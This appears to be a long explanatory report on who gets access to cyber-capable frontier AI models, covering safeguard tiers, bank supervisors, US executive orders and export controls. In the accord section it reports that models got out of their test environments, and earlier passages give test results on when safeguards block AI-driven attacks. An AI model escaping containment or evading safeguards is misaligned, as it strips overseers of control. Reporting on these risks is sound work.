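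The water utility would most likely apply for Defense Access. Anthropic says that operating critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify anyone for the top tier. If the utility wanted an outside firm to test its network by attacking it, that firm would have to apply and get a further approval to work for clients.

Anthropic relies on the applicant's word for some of the conditions. It can see whether an account has more than 75 users, and an organisation that exceeds this limit has its access suspended. But organisations only attest to the background checks, and in-house teams confirm for themselves that someone with authority over the target has approved each test, which is a weaker check than contacting the owner directly.

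In Anthropic's test of Opus 5.5, the effect of the safeguards depended heavily on the user's access tier. The model attempted ten multi-stage attack challenges five times each. Without verification, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 (68%), nearly the same as its 67.6% success rate with no safeguards. For tasks like these, a dishonest user who obtained Red Team Access would face hardly any real-time obstacle, and Anthropic would have to rely on its vetting and monitoring.

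Every tier prohibits denial-of-service attacks, extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees violations of its policies. An organisation can also lose access if it uses the programme to serve customers without approval. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

### What screening misses and monitoring adds

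A hypothetical example shows the limits of any such vetting. Suppose 100,000 people apply, 100 of whom are malicious, and screening stops 95% of the malicious applicants but wrongly rejects 2% of the other 99,900. The provider would then admit five malicious users and refuse 1,998 legitimate ones.

Only 95 of the 2,093 refusals, about one in 22, stop a malicious applicant. The screening is still accurate, but malicious applicants are so rare that even a small error rate among legitimate ones produces most of the refusals. A stricter process that stopped 99% of malicious applicants and rejected 10% of legitimate ones would admit one malicious user instead of five, but it would turn away 9,990 legitimate people, some of whom would have used the model to repair software that other people depend on.

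In the example, all malicious applicants are equally easy to catch. In practice, the five who got through would probably be those with the best forged documents and the most money, so they could do more harm than five typical malicious applicants.

Screening also cannot catch an account that becomes dangerous later. The provider in the example admits 97,907 users. If thieves took over one account in 10,000, there would be about ten malicious users in addition to the five that screening missed. Monitoring can find both groups because it looks at what the accounts do. If it detected 80% of these 15 and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, investigators would have 12 real cases among roughly 110 alerts. A small team could examine those by hand, though they might be too late to prevent the first attacks.

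Monitoring requires records. Since June, Anthropic has kept all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, with exemptions for some organisations, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, like those by GTG-1002. But the records may contain a hospital's source code or a utility's network plan, and some customers will not want an AI company to store them. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store these records in cloud systems they control, through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

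The evidence that outsiders reached Mythos Preview in April, partly through a contractor, comes from press reports. Anthropic's announcement of the June expansion doesn't mention the reported breach, but says every new organisation must meet security requirements before getting access. If the reports are right, choosing partners carefully did not prevent the breach, because partners and suppliers bring in their own staff and contractors. Limiting access to named users and managed devices addresses that problem more directly than further checks on the organisation's identity.

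### Objections to restricting the models

Rob Thomas of IBM has objected that scrutiny improves security more than concealment does. Security engineers have long distrusted systems that are safe only as long as nobody examines them, and wider access to a model lets more people look for flaws in software and in the model itself. A restricted release also makes the developer's claims harder to check, a problem already evident with Anthropic's report on GTG-1002.

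The flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg are partial evidence against Thomas's position. They remained for decades even though anyone could read the code. Open code was not enough without the skill to notice the mistakes, which Mythos Preview had. But this also means that people outside Glasswing lacked the best tool for examining their own software. Anthropic acknowledged this in June, when it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

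The strongest reply to Thomas is that attackers can use a new flaw within hours, while a repair has to be tested and then reach every machine. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers benefit first. This supports delaying wider access to the most dangerous functions by some months, provided that the chosen defenders use the delay to make repairs. The low patch count is therefore a more serious problem for Glasswing than the secrecy.

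Others could argue that restricted access brings a commercial advantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were among the first to have it, and a smaller competitor without it would find it harder to match their results. Anthropic also sells security tools, and it can easily advertise a model described as too dangerous for the public.

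In Anthropic's defence, it gave away a lot of usage, more than halved the price within two months and later let individuals apply. In August it added $35 million in credits for open-source security, described in its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. It also gave up the sales it could have made by releasing Mythos Preview to everyone in April. These steps don't settle what its motives were, but it has a conflict of interest even if they were good, because it profits from access, decides who gets it and reviews second applications from anyone it rejects. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such projects. In October, it was still running admissions itself, and the US government was involved only in reviews for the top tier.

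Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on OpenAI's Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Defenders sometimes need to carry out an attack to test a repair, and the lower tiers are the most likely to block it. A large company can apply for the higher tier, but a small utility is more likely to depend on a testing firm, which it may not be able to afford. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page now offers defenders $1 billion in credits. OpenAI says these will help government agencies and providers of essential services that have few resources, though credits alone do not give a utility the staff to repair the flaws the model finds.

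## Banks, financial supervisors and access to Mythos

JPMorganChase was the only bank that Anthropic named when it released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Banks elsewhere run much of the same software and constantly send one another money, so a break-in at one can quickly affect the rest. By July, European authorities were treating access to the model as a question of financial stability, meaning the ability of banks, markets and payment systems to keep working under stress.

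### Who had the model, from April to November

Regulators in the United States, Britain and the EU soon held talks with bank executives about what Mythos could do and how banks might strengthen their defences, according to S&P Global (2026). Within weeks, several more of the largest American banks had access to the model. Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and BNY confirmed their access on earnings calls, and Gulf Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Bank of America and Citigroup had it too. Senior bankers and regulators in Europe knew of no European institution with access.

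European banks got some help indirectly. ING, the largest Dutch bank, worked with suppliers inside Project Glasswing to put protections in place, and UBS kept in close contact with technology partners that were testing the model. This helps with flaws in software a bank buys but does little for programs the bank wrote itself, because its suppliers don't normally have that code.

Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 economies. In May, Anthropic agreed to his request to brief the FSB's members on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic to Brief Central Banks as Mythos Triggers Financial Security Fears* (McCann, 2026). China is a member, and six months earlier Anthropic had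 blamed the Chinese state for the GTG-1002 campaign. A briefing detailed enough to help a central bank would also help a hostile government if any of the flaws were still unfixed. Neither Anthropic nor the FSB said publicly how much detail the briefing would contain.

On 29 May, Bailey said that British banks still did not have the model. He told Bloomberg TV that Anthropic was willing to share it on a trial basis, but that the matter had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration" (CNA's *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*). Ten days earlier, McCann had written that British banks reportedly gained access in April. Harriet Rees, the chief information officer of Starling Bank and a government-appointed adviser on AI in finance, later said that a very small number of banks in Britain had the model, mainly the UK operations of American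 lenders. This may explain why the two earlier accounts differ.

In June, the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models, and at the end of the month it allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to trusted American organisations. By mid-July, Anthropic had begun supplying Mythos 5 to organisations abroad. But the head of one of Britain's largest banks said the big British lenders still had no date for access, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK banks face cybersecurity risks amid restricted access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026).

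The EU agency ENISA also waited longer than early reports suggested. Anthropic offered it access in late May, and the Financial Times counted it among the new Glasswing members in June, but they then negotiated for months over what ENISA could use. The European Commission confirmed in September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. By then, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı* reported that at first only organisations in the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

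The UK AI Security Institute did not get Mythos 5.1 to test before its release either, the first time Anthropic had left it out. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* gives no confirmed reason, but reports that British officials were concerned about a wider "protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Not all of those companies were withholding access, since the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only a week earlier.

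By November, a bank had two newer ways to use the model: applying to Anthropic's expanded verification programme, or scanning its own code with Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, if Anthropic offered that product in its country. It is unclear how many large British and eurozone banks have gained access either way. Many banks already use Anthropic's ordinary models. Barclays, for example, processes about 120,000 client emails a day with Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work*. The dispute is therefore about the cyber abilities of a few models, and European banks can depend on Anthropic for daily work without having access to its best tool for checking their security.

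### How software flaws could disrupt payments

In April, three European supervisory sources told Reuters that they were not yet overly concerned and were assessing Mythos through their existing checks. By June, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, had raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" (ESRB, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system*, 2026).

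The ESRB explains its reasoning in its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026). Someone who finds a serious flaw usually gives the software's maker 90 days to repair it before publishing the details. Banks then test the repair before installing it, because a faulty update can stop a critical system. This worked while serious flaws were rarely found and attackers needed days or weeks to write a working exploit. The ESRB says frontier models can write one in minutes or hours, and it expects them to find more flaws.

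Many banks also run a mix of systems, some of them decades old, and the makers of the oldest products may no longer issue patches. Without patches, a bank has to replace the system or protect it in other ways, both of which take longer than installing a patch.

Suppose a bank can test and install 50 critical patches a month and normally receives 40. If the number it receives rises to 120, its backlog grows by 70 a month and reaches 210 after three months. The bank could halve its testing and install 100 a month, but the backlog would still grow by 20 a month, and the less-tested patches would probably cause some outages. The ESRB fears that banks will face this choice between staying exposed to attackers and risking outages by patching too fast.

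A flaw in a cloud service or an open-source component that dozens of banks use can let attackers hit them at the same time, and a bank's backup system may contain the same flaw. Banks that nobody attacked can also be affected. A bank that expects €500 million from another at noon may need the money for its own payments an hour later. If the sending bank is offline, the receiving bank has to borrow or delay its payments, and customers who hear of delays may withdraw their deposits. Businesses outside finance would be affected too, such as a water utility that could not pay its staff or its chlorine supplier. The chain of events the ESRB describes ends in systemic disruption and a loss of confidence, and the International Monetary Fund warned in May of "a potential macro-financial shock".

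The evidence is stronger for the start of this chain than for the end. Glasswing's partners reported far more flaws than patches, and an ENISA spokesperson told S&P Global that current ways of disclosing flaws and deploying patches could become "structurally inadequate". But the ESRB cites no case in which an AI-assisted attack spread from bank to bank through payments. Large banks also monitor their networks, whereas the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos on undefended ranges. Some cybersecurity experts told Reuters that fears of unfettered hacking were overstated. Jeremy Barnum, JPMorgan's chief financial officer, said the latest models had drawn more attention to a development the bank had long been dealing with.

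Supervisors have reason to prepare anyway, because the consequences of being wrong are serious and better patching also helps against ordinary attackers. The ESRB also expects AI to strengthen defences, but only gradually over the next few years. In the meantime, it thinks attackers will gain more because they don't have to keep a payment system running while they work.

### Whether more banks should have it

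Wider access would let more banks look for flaws in their own systems before attackers do. It would also mean more people could misuse the model or let unauthorised people use it. The ESRB accepts both points. It wants "adequate and proportionate access" for the EU and its member states, and it warns that attackers will probably obtain comparable models eventually, through leaks, theft, open access or their own development.

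If each organisation with access had a 0.5% chance per year of letting outsiders reach the model, 200 organisations would average one such leak a year. Glasswing was roughly that size after its June expansion. Adding the 110 banks that the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises directly would raise the average to 1.55 leaks a year. Each new bank would also add another list of unrepaired flaws that thieves could steal.

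This is a reason to choose additional users carefully, but not a particular reason to choose American ones. A large European bank is hardly more likely to leak than a large American one, and its failure could do as much damage. Bailey argued that no country could protect its banks by itself because they are "all so heavily interconnected". According to the ESRB, arrangements that favour some countries or types of institution would also fragment the EU's financial market.

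In April, some banks without access complained, asking whether the release had given JPMorgan a commercial advantage. A source expected the matter to be raised with the US Treasury. JPMorgan declined to comment. The complaint about JPMorgan in particular was much weaker once several American rivals had the model too, but it still applied to large American banks as a group. Smaller American banks had a similar grievance, which US policymakers later responded to with measures for community banks.

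Christian Sewing, the chief executive of Deutsche Bank, disagreed. He said that everyone was trying to get access but that it was right to limit it for now. His view carries some weight because no European bank was known to have the model at the time, and his own stood to gain from a wider release. In July, the British security firm Darktrace also defended the temporary restrictions as a safety measure rather than an attempt to shut Britain out (Koopman, 2026, *Darktrace*).

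The backlog of patches is a further reason for caution. A bank that already has 210 patches waiting gains little from a tool that finds 500 more flaws, unless the tool also helps it decide which to fix first or write the fixes. Access is most useful to a bank with a lot of its own code and enough engineers to fix it. By that test, there was a strong case for including the largest British and eurozone banks early, at least once Anthropic had judged similar American banks safe enough. A small bank that buys nearly all its software would benefit more from its suppliers having access and from having staff to install their patches.

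Rees instead urged Britain to build its own AI models and infrastructure, and to develop ties with AI companies in countries such as France and China. That would make British banks less dependent on decisions in Washington. But building a competitive model takes time, and Rees herself said Britain did not have two years. A bank that switched to another foreign supplier would still have to trust that supplier with sensitive code.

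### How far supervisors trail the firms they oversee

The authorities dealing with these questions often know little about how financial firms use AI. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre, surveyed 350 financial institutions and fintech companies, more than 140 AI vendors, and 130 central banks and financial authorities across 151 countries. It worked with the Bank for International Settlements, the International Monetary Fund and other international bodies, and gathered the answers between October 2025 and January 2026. Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) reports the results:

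- Financial firms were adopting AI at more than twice the rate of their supervisors, and only about two in ten authorities reported advanced adoption.
- Only 24% of authorities collected data on how the industry uses AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years.
- OpenAI supplied 69% of all respondents and 76% of those in the industry. Google's share was slightly above 50%, and Anthropic's was somewhat over a third.

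The lack of data is more worrying than the adoption gap. A supervisor can reasonably use less AI than a bank does, because it does not need to handle the bank's client emails. But if it does not know which banks use which provider, it cannot tell how many would lose a service at once if one provider failed. The heavy reliance on OpenAI makes this a practical problem.

The survey had about 620 respondents across 151 countries, an average of roughly four per country, which is too few to judge any one country's supervisors. The answers also predate Mythos, and some authorities may have started collecting data since. The researchers recommend that regulators use AI agents themselves to keep up with the systems they oversee. That could be hard for authorities in emerging economies, which often lack the necessary data and skills, as Harish Natarajan of the World Bank pointed out at the report's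 launch.

### What supervisors asked of banks, and what was binding

On 7 July, the ECB gave the banks it directly supervises until 31 October to submit an action plan against AI-enabled attacks. Its letter to their chief executives, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), asked the banks to speed up patching, improve monitoring and check whether their suppliers could keep pace. Banks were to protect internet-connected systems first. Over the longer term, they were to replace outdated technology and practise recovering from attacks, including attacks through a supplier.

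What the ECB asked of banks did not depend on their access to Mythos. Claudia Buch, who chairs its supervisory board, described a long-term change in the threat that was not "tied to any single tool". She suggested that banks use AI-based scanning where appropriate, with human oversight and after assessing the risks. To free up staff, the ECB postponed an annual questionnaire on IT risk from September to February 2027. Having the model did not excuse a bank from the plan. Pape noted in *ECB tells banks* that the deadline also applied to the eurozone subsidiaries of JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley.

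The letter relied on existing law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that obliges financial firms to manage technology risks, including those from suppliers. Banks were asked to consider the measures in the letter's annex but could choose others. They could hardly ignore the request, though, because the ECB teams that received their plans also supervise them and can press them to correct failings. In October, Frank Elderson, the vice-chair of the supervisory board, said that the ECB had instructed banks to increase their IT budgets where needed, according to *EZB/Elderson* (2026). Buch's letter had asked managers only to assess whether those budgets were sufficient.

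The ESRB's warning had less legal force. It was addressed mainly to authorities and imposed no duties on banks or AI companies. On 31 July, the EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets followed with a joint statement on a consistent approach to the same risks (A&O Shearman's *ESAs statement on mitigating ICT risks from frontier AI models* (2026)).

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, called in the spring for timely patching, multifactor authentication and the use of AI in defence, according to PYMNTS's *ECB Governor Sounds Warnings on AI and Stablecoins* (2026). In November, it gave its examiners a framework for assessing banks' own use of AI. The OCC said the framework creates no new requirements or supervisory expectations, as The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory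 Framework* (2026) explains.

None of these measures requires an AI company to give a bank access. Regulators have more say over how dependable a bank's suppliers are. Rohit Dhawan, the head of AI at Lloyds Banking Group and another government adviser, suggested that Britain designate AI companies as critical suppliers to finance, as it had just done with four American cloud providers. Designation would bring the AI companies under the oversight of financial regulators.

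The EU already has a similar arrangement under DORA, and published its first list of critical suppliers in November 2025. A lead authority can examine how each supplier manages risk and make recommendations, but banks remain responsible for keeping their own services running. According to Libnanews' *Banks*, the ECB will review banks' dependence on cloud providers as part of its priorities for 2027 to 2029. It wants to know whether a bank could maintain or restore critical functions if a supplier stopped providing its services.

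## Executive Order 14409 and government selection of early users

European supervisors could press banks to prepare for AI-enabled attacks but had no say over who could use Mythos. The US government gave itself a role in such decisions through Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its first partners.

Earlier drafts of the order were stricter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An early draft would have made government review of new models mandatory, and a draft from May gave the government 90 days with each model. Trump called off the signing in May, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation. The version he signed in June gives the government 30 days and makes participation voluntary.

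### From a classified test to a list of partners

Section 3 gave federal agencies until 1 August to set up a review process for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes these steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of a model's cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
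2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on meets the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that get early access.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners, which can come months before its public release. If a developer planned to give a model to its partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 December, the government's access could start on 1 September. The order does not explain how the period works for a model that goes straight to the public. Press reports, such as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, often describe the 30 days as a period before public release instead.

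The review can delay the defenders whom early access is supposed to help. A 90-day review would use up a quarter to a half of the 6 to 12 months' head start that Anthropic expected Glasswing to give defenders, while a 30-day review would use up a twelfth to a sixth. This is a security argument for the shorter period, in addition to the commercial one that the industry made. But a shorter review also leaves less time for testing. Thirty days contain about 21 working days, barely more than the 20 that Charnock and colleagues assume for their shallowest level of outside access, and the order sets no minimum.

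The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets a classified threshold, and that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria. Developers can ask about their own models, and the order lets agencies share assessments "as appropriate". A published test would show attackers what the NSA worries about and let developers train their models to get a particular score, but keeping the test secret means nobody outside the process can judge whether the threshold is sensible.

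An intelligence agency is also an unusual choice for this role. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the review as time for agencies to probe models for offensive and defensive uses. An agency that breaks into foreign networks might use the model to find a flaw that it would rather exploit than report. The order calls for "appropriate" limits on how the government uses its access but does not specify them.

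The order does not give the government power to block a release. Under clause 3(c), "nothing in this section" authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without an existing statute or a new act of Congress. The clause limits only section 3 and leaves the government's other powers unchanged. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used one of those powers, export controls, against Anthropic.

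### Small operators and Gold Eagle

Section 2 gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would, among other things, make it easier for state and local authorities and critical infrastructure operators to get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order's examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which would include the hypothetical water utility. Few of these organizations would have met the criteria for Project Glasswing.

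However, it would not gain a right to a model, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. The order also depends on money Congress has already approved, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how agencies would pay for the additional tools and services.

Section 2 also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, working with AI companies and infrastructure operators. Without coordination, three companies might scan the same open-source program and each report the same flaw to its volunteer maintainers, while nobody scans another program that hospitals depend on. A clearinghouse can divide up the scanning, confirm that flaws are real, combine duplicate reports and tell maintainers which flaws to fix first.

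The administration named it Gold Eagle. Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, said on 14 July that it had started earlier that month and that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute was helping to develop the platform, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *백악관, 사이버 보안 민관협력 허브 ‘골드이글’ 출범*. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle was already taking in and ranking flaws from several industries, but gave no numbers. McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* noted that the system was not open to the public and that it was unclear who would be able to use it.

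Companies also had a legal reason to hesitate. A 2015 federal law gives companies that share information about cyber threats some protection from lawsuits. Two weeks after the launch, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned that Congress had authorised the law's core protections only until 30 September.

The Congressional Research Service thinks the clearinghouse could strengthen defences if it delivers useful information in time. It also warns that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems would create a target for attackers. Much of this risk depends on how quickly software makers repair flaws. If the clearinghouse received 100 new flaws a day and each took 60 days to repair, a thief who copied the list would get about 6,000 usable flaws. Cutting the repair time to 30 days would halve that number.

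But faster repair can also cause disruption. In November, *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, described recent outages at banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies after they installed patches for flaws that AI had found. The ESRB had warned European banks of this risk in the summer. The outages suggest that a clearinghouse needs to help organisations test patches as well as distribute them.

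### GPT-5.6 and the partner lists

On 26 June, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but held back the public launch. It had already shown the models to the government, and wrote that at the government's request it was starting with "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) also quotes the company calling the limit a "short-term step". OpenAI expected a broader release within weeks and was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

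Sharing the names could have meant informing the government or asking for its approval. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) treats it as approval, describing the users as vetted by the federal government and OpenAI as under pressure. In its statement, OpenAI confirmed that the government asked for the restriction but didn't say what would have happened if it had refused. It had, however, just seen the government force Anthropic to cut off users.

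The request also went further than the order. The voluntary framework was not due for another five weeks, and section 3 covers giving partners early access to a model but does not mention delaying access for everyone else.

Three weeks later, CNBC reported that the administration was now dictating which organisations got frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the report, which cited two unnamed people, and said that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak now required government approval through Gold Eagle. Other accounts of the report are more cautious. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* says that Gold Eagle "could" give the White House a decisive role, and that the two programmes might need approval if the plan took effect. Income Magazine's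 *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele* attributes the claim about Gold Eagle to a single source. These accounts are better evidence that officials planned to approve partners than that they were already doing so.

A White House official told CNBC that the administration did not approve model releases, that cooperation was voluntary, and that companies decided when and how widely to release their models. This does not settle who has the final say if the government objects to a particular partner. K&L Gates reads Gold Eagle as carrying out only the clearinghouse provision and not changing the process in section 3. If so, Gold Eagle has no formal role in choosing partners, though officials could still use their contacts there to influence the lists.

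### How voluntary the cooperation is

Critics with quite different politics reached similar conclusions. On the day OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had in practice created an involuntary approval system. The progressive Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the later framework voluntary in name only.

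Some of the evidence supports the White House. Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted their strongest cyber models before the order, so they had their own reasons to start with selected users. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive". But he had little to gain from criticising officials who could delay his next model, so his praise is weak evidence that OpenAI felt free to refuse.

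The best evidence of coercion is a statement by Emil Michael, the vice chair of the White House's AI task force. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he said that the administration would probably use export controls again against a company that did not "cooperate". Cato calls this "jawboning", which means threatening sanctions to get an agreement that officials could not otherwise require. Shortly before Mythos Preview appeared, the Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using the company's technology.

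Cooperation under the order is legally voluntary, but refusing carries a risk that is hard to estimate. Ropes & Gray expects voluntary arrangements to become a standard that companies cannot easily ignore, even without threats. If most developers submit their models, customers and courts may ask why a particular developer did not.

Government selection could still improve on selection by the companies. Officials may know which utilities a foreign group is targeting, and they do not earn money from access to the model. But Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at Cato, warned that the government could use the choice of partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Unlike Anthropic's own programme, the order contains no criteria for choosing partners and no procedure for those rejected.

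### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The order required them to design it with AI developers, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August. The companies may have given advice without seeing the text. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the tests already under way. A developer that was not at the briefing would find it hard to decide whether to join.

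Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the administration had not disclosed the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework. The framework was still secret as of 10 September, and CBS News pointed out that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say who had taken part. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to release the framework. That month, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted-partner programme as possibly one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America", even though outsiders were confused about the programme.

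In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unanswered the questions of which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review in the United States, and the UK AI Security Institute also tested it before release, which suggests that the framework contains no blanket ban on sharing. The terms could differ for other models.

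The secrecy also makes it hard to check whether the framework has the coverage gaps that the Congressional Research Service identified, because the public has no list of participants, no threshold and no test results. Dangerous models could escape review if a major developer stays out or the agencies define "covered" too narrowly. A covered model could also pass with its risks undetected if the review is too short.

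The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the main civilian testing body, provides little independent information. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said a White House office had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear this could lead the centre to soften its findings, while others think it might bring it more money and influence.

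### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose name uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the same agreement the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to ensure the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects this promise to incidents Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, in which models got out of their test environments. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them separately. Both report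 to an independent committee of the company's board. None of these measures concerns which customers get a model, so the accord does not settle the dispute over partner lists.

At a meeting on 3 December, the administration and the companies agreed that each company would have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also "aim" for the board committees to meet by the January date. The first auditors could therefore start work a month before the minimum standards are in place.

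The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Its text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, leaves open whether Congress or regulators should later turn the measures into law. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests the accord could still be enforced, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, might punish a company that breaks a public promise.

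The new dates would help the FTC, which could easily establish that a company had hired no auditor by the end of December. Proving that controls were not "robust" would be much harder, because the accord does not define the word. Cato welcomes the companies' freedom to choose their auditors because it avoids government licensing, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The accord would also not bind a new developer that never signed it.

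### The government's undefined powers

Cato mainly objects that the companies' duties have become clearer but the government's have not. No document identifies the agency that judges whether a company has kept its commitments, or explains when a failure is serious enough for sanctions. Cato also asks whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, and whether the penalty for a bad one would be a fine or a ban. It worries that a president could withdraw a model for political reasons and call it a security measure.

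The administration argues that security and rapid innovation both depend on close cooperation with industry. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to protect critical infrastructure and keep the American lead in AI. In October, Cairncross warned against overregulation and urged deeper collaboration to counter China (Starks, *National cyber director*, 2026). The argument has some merit, because models improved so much between April and September that a detailed rule written in the spring might have been out of date by autumn, while officials can change an informal arrangement in days.

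This flexibility does not justify leaving the government's own limits vague. The administration could keep test questions secret while publishing who decides, on what grounds, and how a company can appeal. Without such rules, a lot depends on individual officials. In *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an October article from Slaughter and May, American lawyers raised the concern that a small number of people were making these decisions. A month later, the administration replaced Cairncross, who had been responsible for carrying out the order, with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer.

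Companies have some recourse to the courts, although Cato claims they have none. Anthropic, for example, has sued to overturn the Pentagon's label. But a bank or utility left off a partner list would have a much weaker case, because the order gives it no enforceable rights and there are no published criteria it could accuse officials of ignoring.

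## The June 2026 export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Export controls are compulsory, unlike the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used them to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days.

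### From launch to withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, describes an order to cut off access for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

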